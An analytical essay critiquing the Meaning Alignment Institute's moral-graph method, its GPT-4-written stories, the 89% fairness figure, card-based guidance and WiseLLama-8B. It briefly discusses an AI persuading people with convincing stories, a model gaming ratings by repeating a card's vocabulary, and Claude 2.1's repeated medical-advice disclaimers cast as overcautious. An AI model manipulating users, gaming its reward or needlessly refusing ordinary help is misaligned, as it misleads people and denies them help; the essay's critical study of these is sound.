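People might judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A, which makes a cycle in the graph with no winner. Majority votes can produce a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is about which group gets its way. For those cases they suggest separate models for different people, or another method such as voting. Their graph contained one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows when they ranked the cards.

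The study treats the lack of cycles in its graph as a sign that Americans could build a coherent one. But a cycle can appear only where arrows link each card to the next, and the study's 100 arrows covered less than 3% of the possible pairs of cards, so there were few places where one could have appeared. The graph's consistency could also have come from GPT-4, if it always wrote stories that led from strict values to gentler ones and participants accepted most of them.

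The researchers left out a comparison when two values really conflicted and no third value balanced them, which happened about 4% of the time. The graph then gives no recommendation, so the model has to use its own judgement. This is more sensible than forcing a winner.

The low figure doesn't show that real conflicts are rare, because GPT-4 wrote stories only for cards it had already grouped as possible versions of each other. A card about protecting the unborn child and a card about the girl's freedom would probably never have ended up in the same group, so participants couldn't have disagreed about them. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the result as pluralistic because it leaves room for several values. To judge that claim, a reader would also need to know which pairs the software never offered.

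### What 89% of participants agreed to

After the process, the researchers showed participants their own value in the graph with two of its neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% of participants said yes.

The figure then appears in support of several different claims.

| Where | What the figure supports |
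|---|---|
| Results section of the 2024 paper | Participants thought their value's position was fair |
| Appendix on ideology in the same paper | People with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own |
| *Full-Stack Alignment* | Participants agreed that both the process and the output were fair |

The appendix refers readers to the results section, which includes the question about fairness but no question about endorsement. Klingefjord and colleagues may have asked a second question that happened to produce the same percentage, but more probably they interpreted the answers to one question in two ways.

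The difference matters because people can easily think a result is fair without agreeing with it. Someone whose candidate loses an election may think the count was fair and still believe that the other candidate will be a disaster. Similarly, the mother who values discipline may think it fair that her card ranks below curiosity, since most people voted that way, and go on valuing discipline. If 89% had endorsed a wiser value ahead of their own, that would be striking evidence of reflection. The figure is instead good evidence that participants accepted the procedure.

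The question was also comfortable, because everyone who answered it could see a value that others had judged less wise than theirs. Nobody learned that their own value had come last. A harder question would show participants only the winning card and ask whether they would now want a chatbot to follow it instead of their own.

Edelman and colleagues also go beyond the question when they report that participants agreed the process was fair, because the question was only about the position of a single card. A participant could think their card was in the right place without having an opinion about how GPT-4 wrote the stories, or knowing that it wrote them to make the change look like a gain.

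### What speaks for the stories

Klingefjord and colleagues compare their stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question before deciding it and judge better because they learn from each other. In their survey, 70.3% of participants said they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they gained respect for the other participants. People vote better when they have reasons to consider, and a story is an easy way to give them reasons in fifteen minutes.

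In a citizens' assembly, however, the reasons come from other citizens, who can answer questions and object. The study's participants read cards from other people's interviews and may well have learned something from them, but GPT-4 wrote the reasoning that connected one card to another, in the voice of a person who didn't exist.

The researchers also argue that people can judge a change without having lived through it. This must be true to some extent, or nobody could learn from a novel or advise a friend. The claim is easier to believe when the person judging has some experience of both values. Most parents know what it is like both to insist and to encourage, but few of the people who judged stories about abortion had faced that decision.

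Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the greatest weakness when they list model bias as a limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with accounts of real changes from participants' interviews. This would be a great improvement, because a real person could then say whether the account of their change was right.

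Their data already included one such account. The Christian woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card had come to oppose abortion as she matured in her faith, and she clearly saw this as a change for the better.

Other people have left a strict church and describe that as growing up. If the graph used real accounts, it would contain sincere stories of change in both directions, and cycles would probably become common. The graph would look less tidy, but a reader could see where people's experiences differ.

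### Two older ideas about reflection

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a well-known philosophical model of how a person reflects. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles. Where they conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and she continues until they fit together. Edelman and colleagues briefly mention it as one way people can justify one standard over another.

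The mother might decide, for instance, that curiosity is wiser than discipline, then realise that following it would mean leaving the boy at his computer until midnight, since he is obviously fascinated. She is certain this is wrong, so she goes back and changes the value. The moral graph has no such step. Participants judge a general change from one card to another, but are never shown a case where following the card they judged wiser would be wrong and asked to reconsider.

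Reflective equilibrium has weaknesses that the graph avoids. Two people who start with different judgements may both reach an equilibrium and still disagree, with no particular reason to consider each other's views. Reaching equilibrium also takes far longer than a survey. The graph brings in other people's values from the beginning, so participants may meet considerations they would never have thought of alone. The two methods could be combined by having each participant test the winning card on a few difficult cases before voting.

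Coherent extrapolated volition is an AI safety proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wish they were. It should act where those wishes agree and not where they conflict. The AI would therefore have to work out where everyone's reflection would lead and act on the result.

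Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody knows how an AI would do this, and that people would have to trust a prediction of their own future views that they couldn't inspect. They would rather "take a snapshot of what humans care about" and train a model on that. The objection is strong because anyone can read a card and trace an arrow back to the votes behind it, whereas a prediction of humanity's wiser self could contain almost anything.

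But a snapshot leaves out the view that people would hold after more thought, which Yudkowsky wanted to include. The arrows are supposed to supply that view, but they show what people think today about a short story. The two proposals also share a difficulty, because in both an AI has to represent what wiser people would think, either by predicting it or by writing the story, and ordinary people have to decide whether to believe the result.

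The difficulty would grow if the institute's longer-term hopes came true. Klingefjord and colleagues imagine a superintelligent AI that adds new values and arrows to the graph while people check each step. They take the stories as evidence that people can judge claimed gains in wisdom. They also take participants' acceptance of values ranked above their own as evidence that people can judge reasoning that is better than their own. Neither result shows that participants would reject a bad step if it came with a convincing story. Edelman and colleagues list a closely related problem as unsolved: how to tell whether an AI that helps people think about their values is assisting or manipulating them.

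### A test of the arrows

The institute could learn a lot from reversed stories. For each pair of cards, GPT-4 or a newer model would write one story in each direction, with the same instructions and length. A different group of participants would read each story, and a third group would see the two cards without a story. The table shows how to read some possible results for discipline and curiosity.

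| "Became wiser" in the story from discipline to curiosity | "Became wiser" in the story from curiosity to discipline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | Participants see a gain in one direction, and the arrow is right |
| 80% | 75% | The stories persuade people whichever way they run, and there should be no arrow |
| 45% | 40% | Neither change looks like a gain |
| 35% | 80% | The arrow points the wrong way |

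With 20 pairs, three versions of each and 30 people per version, the test would need 1,800 judgements, or three from each of 600 participants. For a single pair, it could detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. Averaged over all 20 pairs, it could detect a gap of about six points, which is enough to show whether direction matters at all.

A few of the pairs should contain a change that is clearly for the worse. For example, the narrator might stop listening to his children and learn to win them over with presents. If half the participants agreed that he had become wiser, the stories would be too persuasive to use, and so would an AI that extended the graph this way.

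Reversed stories still concern fictional people, so the institute should also interview real people again after a year. These participants would see no stories and no finished card, because either might influence their later answers. Suppose that 20 out of 200 people had moved from discipline to curiosity and only 4 the other way. That would support the arrow, particularly if those who moved could say what they had learned. If the numbers were 20 and 18, people would be moving between the two values without either being wiser.

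Someone could still drift in one direction because of fashion, so the researchers should also look at choices. This is easy because the definition of "wiser" implies that a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one. Researchers could give a mother who has moved from discipline to curiosity a series of new cases in the same context. In one, her son is fascinated by everything except the subject of a test he will fail on Friday. If she still looks for ways to make him sit down and work, she still needs discipline, so curiosity hasn't replaced it.

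## Guiding and judging a model with the cards

A moral graph is useful to a developer only if it changes what a model writes. The simplest way to use one is to let a model look up cards while it talks to a user, which requires no training. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this in a demonstration with GPT-4 and left the harder job of training a model on the graph for later work.

### Looking up a card during a conversation

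The model looks for a card before every reply. For example, it would look for one before answering a mother who writes that her son has lost interest in school and won't do his homework.

1. The model writes a short description of the situation, such as "When motivation is an issue".
2. It matches this description to the contexts attached to the arrows in the graph.
3. It fetches the card with the highest PageRank score in that context, which might be "Igniting Curiosity".
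4. It works out which of the card's attention policies apply. It can't see anybody's eyes light up, but it can look for "OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions".
5. It writes the answer, perhaps one that asks what the boy does at his computer all day.

If the mother then writes that she screamed at him last night and hasn't stopped crying, the model identifies a new context, such as "When advising someone in distress", and probably fetches a different card. Klingefjord and colleagues think this keeps the values in the graph from conflicting, because each one applies only while its context lasts.

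The result depends on the description in the first step. Klingefjord and colleagues write that language models already produce such descriptions well, but they give no figures. GPT-4 also generated all the contexts in the graph from three messages, so a question about a dying father's will might have no close match, and the nearest context could bring up an unsuitable card. A card that no arrow touches has no context, so the model would never fetch it. In a context with only one arrow, a majority vote among perhaps 15 people decides which value guides the model for everyone in that situation.

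The Meaning Alignment Institute also pointed out in 2023 that developers often split a job into a chain of prompts, so the model receives only part of it and may lack the context to judge what is at stake. For example, a model may be given one paragraph to translate without any indication that it comes from a letter evicting a family.

Newer models could avoid some of these problems. All 85 cards total around 4,000 words, which a current model can read at once, so it could choose a card without matching descriptions. An auditor would then have to trust the model's report of which card it used.

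### The parent whose son refuses Ritalin

In the demonstration, one of the paper's authors played a parent whose son doesn't want to take the Ritalin prescribed for his attention. The parent adds that the boy hates how it makes him feel and is bored at school. In the last message, the parent doesn't believe much else is possible and is overwhelmed because the teachers get angry when the boy skips the drug.

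GPT-4 answered this parent using cards from the case study. The paper prints the context above each card and highlights the attention policies GPT-4 applied, so a reader can follow how it arrived at the reply. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this much clearer than written principles. To show the difference, they gave the same parent's messages to Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023.

Claude 2.1 twice said it couldn't give medical advice. It suggested talking to the boy and his doctor about how the drug makes him feel, and asking his teachers how to keep him engaged. When the parent was overwhelmed, it offered sympathy, recommended a second medical opinion if the parent had concerns, and advised staying hopeful.

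One of the principles shown with these replies favours the response that least gives the impression of medical authority. This principle is specific, and its effect on the replies is easy to see. The principle shown with the last reply is about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security", which has very little to do with an exhausted parent. So the example supports the complaint about vagueness only for the second principle.

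The comparison can't show that cards work better than principles, for several reasons:

- The two sets of replies come from different models made by different companies. Claude 2.1 might have been just as cautious with a values card, and GPT-4 might have been just as helpful with a principle.
- GPT-4 had instructions to reason about its card before answering. Claude 2.1 had instructions to pick the most relevant principle, but the principles are written for comparing two answers during training, and here it had only one.
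- The main text says that the researchers selected the principles, while the caption says that Claude 2.1 did.
- The person playing the parent had helped to invent the cards and knew which system was supposed to do better.
- Klingefjord and colleagues report no scoring of the replies by people who didn't know which was which.

A fair test would give the same current model the parent's last message several times, with a card, with a one-sentence principle from the same participant, with a request to answer wisely, and with no guidance. Parents who have had to decide about medication would read the replies in random order and say which would have helped them. A doctor would check the replies for bad advice, because a card contains no medical facts. A model that followed "Igniting Curiosity" might treat boredom as the boy's whole problem and encourage the parent to drop the drug. The principle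 about medical authority, though stiff, guards against that.

### Do the cards carry over to new situations?

Klingefjord and colleagues also present the Ritalin dialogue as evidence that values from the case study can guide a model in a situation the study didn't ask about. But one of the study's three messages was already about a parent whose schoolboy son refuses to do what he should. A question about whether to report a colleague who drinks at work would have been a harder test.

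The paper's main evidence on this point is that participants chose cards from other messages about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). This may mean that the cards are useful in many situations, or that they are too general to distinguish one situation from another.

The cards are plausibly useful in many situations, since an adviser can find out what a frightened girl or a tired parent cares about. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they weren't accepting everything that sounded nice.

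But a card about helping users think critically would be acceptable almost anywhere, so a model would learn little from having it for one message and not another. If most cards were like that, the 38% would measure only how appealing the average card is.

The way the software picked the cards makes it hard to choose between these readings. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes and the 12 newest, and showed the six closest to the participant's own value. Cards that made no sense outside their original message would have counted against the claim, but they were less likely to appear.

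Averages can also conceal large differences. A card that 70% of people choose for one message and 6% for another has the same 38% average as a card that 38% choose for both, but only the first gives a model a reason to treat the messages differently. The figures are also less precise than they look. Five hundred people who see six cards each make at most 3,000 choices, so a true difference of three or four percentage points could easily go unnoticed, even if each choice were independent.

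A better study would show participants randomly chosen cards and report each card's result on each message. Useful cards would do well on some messages and badly on others, in a pattern that makes sense. For example, people might want the chatbot to look for wise older relatives when it talks to the girl or the parent, but not when it describes the weapons at the Capitol.

Researchers could also test the model's answers by having it reply to the girl's message using each of four different cards, then asking readers to match each reply to its card. If readers did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, the cards would be too general to guide the model, even if people thought them wise.

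### Turning the graph into training data

Looking up cards leaves the model itself unchanged, so a developer who wants the values to shape all its behaviour has to train it. The institute's 2023 plan was to build a reward model, the kind of scoring model that RLHF uses. It would score an answer highly if the answer expressed a wise value, took that value from the right part of the graph and carried it out well. The plan has three parts:

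- f(G, p) takes the whole graph G and a user's message p, and returns the part of the graph that deals with morally similar situations.
- Γ takes that part of the graph and returns the wisest cards in it.
- A rating states how well an answer carries out those cards.

The institute considered only Γ a significant challenge. It proposed a setting, h, for how far Γ should follow the arrows. With a low h, the model uses cards that many participants chose directly, while a higher h leads it to cards several arrows further on, which may be wiser but which fewer participants voted for. The institute hoped to find an h that would make the model wiser than most users would expect but still recognisably based on what they contributed.

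It was probably too optimistic about the other two parts, because their errors add up. If a system found the right part of the graph 90% of the time, picked the right card 90% of the time and rated the answer correctly 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about 65% of the time.

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues described two ways to train on the graph. The first follows the older plan. People or another language model rate several answers to each message by how well they fit the top card for its context. The second skips the ratings. A model writes an answer for every card that applies in a context, and the reward model learns to prefer answers whose cards rank higher in the graph.

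The difference matters when the answers vary in quality. Suppose a model writes "Find out what he loves and build on it" for the card "Igniting Curiosity". For "Inspiring Discipline", it suggests half an hour of work at the same time each day, with the boy choosing which subject comes first. The second answer would help most parents more. If the developer orders answers by the rank of their cards, the vague one comes first. The reward model also learns from rankings of answers, the format the institute had criticised for leaving out people's reasons. An auditor could still look up the card behind each answer, which ordinary rankings don't allow.

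Rating answers by how well they fit a card avoids this problem, but a model can learn to get high ratings by repeating the card's vocabulary, so that every reply to a parent mentions passions and sparks of interest. Tying each card to a context reduces this risk, but Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a model could still push a value too far within that context.

The institute's October 2023 report suggests asking the rater whether an answer expresses "a wise value, and one taken from relevant contexts in the moral graph". This combines two questions, whether the model picked the right card and whether its answer applied that card well. A developer who sees only one low score can't tell whether to fix the search for cards or the writing of the answer.

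### What the institute has trained since

As of October 2026, the institute does not appear to have published any measurements of the model it was training on a larger moral graph, but it has released a different model.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The institute had a language model generate the training conversations, which begin with harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, a chain of prompts led the language model to work out what would be important to attend to in the user's situation and write a response that took this into account. The institute first trained WiseLLama-8B to imitate such responses, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. The institute's *wise-llama* page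 lists two public datasets, one of which contains preferences.

WiseLLama-8B shows that a developer can train a small model to write in terms of attention policies. Those policies came from a language model, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's own values can guide a model. The institute's description of the training doesn't mention interviews, participants or a moral graph, and the institute warns that the model's understanding of values rests on synthetic data.

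The model and the data seem to be part of what Klingefjord promised in his funding proposal, but according to the model's page, there is no accompanying paper. The page also gives no evaluation figures, although he planned to have crowdworkers evaluate the result. In the proposal, he expected a model trained on a graph to show some sense of the moral situation instead of giving lists of bullet points, based on experiments with looking up cards. He wrote that the most likely cause of failure was the graph needing to be much bigger than he thought. Without results, nobody outside the institute can tell whether that happened.

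WiseLLama-8B marks passages of its answers with the kind of choice involved and the attention policy that inspired them, a feature worth copying. In the institute's example, the choice is about "forbidden thrills", the policy is "FEELINGS of being fully alive and present in the moment", and the passage says that extreme sports can give an intense rush of adrenaline. A reader can see which policy is supposed to have inspired the passage, and can object that a rush of adrenaline isn't the same as being present.

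The model writes the policy label before the passage, so the label could influence what follows, but the model might have written the same passage under any label. Researchers could test this by replacing the label with a different one, such as "RISKS to people who depend on me", and letting the model continue. If it still recommended extreme sports in the same words, the original label would not explain the answer.

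### Integrity as something to measure

In December 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute published the essay "Model Integrity", which makes a broader case for training AI agents to act consistently on coherent, well-structured values that people can inspect. Lowe summarised its main intuition as "most people would prefer a compliant assistant, but a cofounder with integrity". An assistant who follows instructions is enough for booking flights, but a co-founder also has to act well when nobody has thought of the right instruction.

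The institute returned to the idea in February 2026 in *Model Integrity and Character*, which contrasts Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official, with a man named Vasily, presumably Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. The post calls these cases extreme and not directly analogous to AI, but argues that models will face situations their rulebooks don't cover and will work inside institutions with bad incentives.

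The co-founder analogy leaves out how people come to trust a co-founder. They have usually known her for years, they can ask what she would do, and they can leave. The institute answers that people can read a model's values, but this helps only if the values predict what the model does. For example, an operator who knows that a model follows "Honest Exchange" should be able to guess how it will handle a customer's complaint.

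It is easy to test whether a card helps people predict a model's answers. One group would read the model's card and a new message, then look at two answers and say which one the model gave. A second group would read a list of rules instead of the card, and a third would read neither. If the people with the card did no better than those with nothing, the values would be open to inspection but of no practical use. If those with rules did best, compliance would keep its main advantage, predictability. Some messages should include instructions that conflict with the card, such as an operator's order to hide a fault from customers, because a model that drops its values whenever an instruction conflicts with them has no more integrity than a compliant one.

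### Whether two judges would agree

Most of these plans need someone to decide whether an answer follows a card. Klingefjord and colleagues say the attention policies make this relatively easy, but they don't report having two people rate the same answers.

Careful judges could disagree about whether a response follows the "Igniting Curiosity" card. Suppose the mother asks about homework, and the chatbot suggests turning the boy's favourite computer game into a maths problem. One judge says this follows the card because it guides someone towards his passions. The other objects that the card refers to the user's passions, and the user is the mother, who hasn't been asked what she enjoys. The card's summary includes helping the user spark curiosity in others, so both judgments are reasonable.

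A more general difficulty is that an attention policy describes what to look for, but a judge sees only what the model wrote. If the girl considering an abortion says she has no family and has just moved to a new town, a model may look for an older person she trusts, find none, and leave mentors out of its answer. A judge who expects the answer to mention mentors would mark it down, although the model did what the card required.

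To measure agreement, two judges would separately read the same answers and say whether each one follows its card. The share on which they agree isn't enough, because judges who say yes to nearly everything agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, each pair of judges reads 100 answers, and each judge says yes in half of the disagreements.

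| | All answers written for the card | Half the answers written for a different card |
|---|---|---|
| Both say that it follows the card | 70 | 45 |
| Both say that it doesn't | 8 | 33 |
| The judges disagree | 22 | 22 |
| Agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 69% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The judges agree equally often in both columns, but only the right-hand column gives good evidence that they can tell answers written for a card from other answers. The test should therefore include many answers that a model wrote for a different card on the same topic. To find out whether cards guide judges better than principles, the same judges would also rate answers against one-sentence principles from the same participants. With 200 answers, a kappa of 0.55 would be uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, so a study of that size could detect only a large advantage for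 the cards.

The judges should also include the person whose interview produced the card. Two strangers may agree on what "Religious Adherence" requires and still approve some replies that that person would reject. If strangers agreed with each other but not with the participants, the cards would have a clear meaning to readers, but not the one the participants intended.

Language models would probably do most of the judging, since training requires far more ratings than people can provide. They would probably have the same weaknesses as when they match cards, because their judgments can change with the wording of the prompt and they agree less with people on close calls. Answers that only partly follow a card will often be close calls.

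*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) compared human annotators' judgements of ambiguous moral situations with the probabilities that three small models gave to each possible answer. The models matched people poorly at first and significantly better after further training. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, on which the institute built WiseLLama. The results are two years old and are weak evidence about current models, but the method suits values cards. If six out of ten people think that an answer follows a card, a good automatic judge should give that answer a probability of about 60%. A developer could then leave the most disputed answers out of the training data.

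Researchers could also check whether a model follows a card without anyone judging its prose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses prompts that give a model a value, its definition and examples of behaviour that reflects it. The model then reads a scenario and picks which of four actions a person who held the value would take. Several of the prompts are rewordings of the same request, so researchers can see whether a choice depends on the phrasing. The same design would work with a card in place of the definition, if the participant who holds the card had picked an action first. The scenario shouldn't contain any of the card's words, or the model could succeed by matching vocabulary.

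For open answers, researchers could write each conversation in two versions that differ in one detail. In one, the girl mentions an aunt who had a child at seventeen, and in the other, an aunt who lives abroad and whom she has never met. A model looking for someone with relevant experience should bring up the aunt only in the first version. If it recommends talking to a trusted relative in both, it has learned a phrase from the card and isn't using what the girl said.
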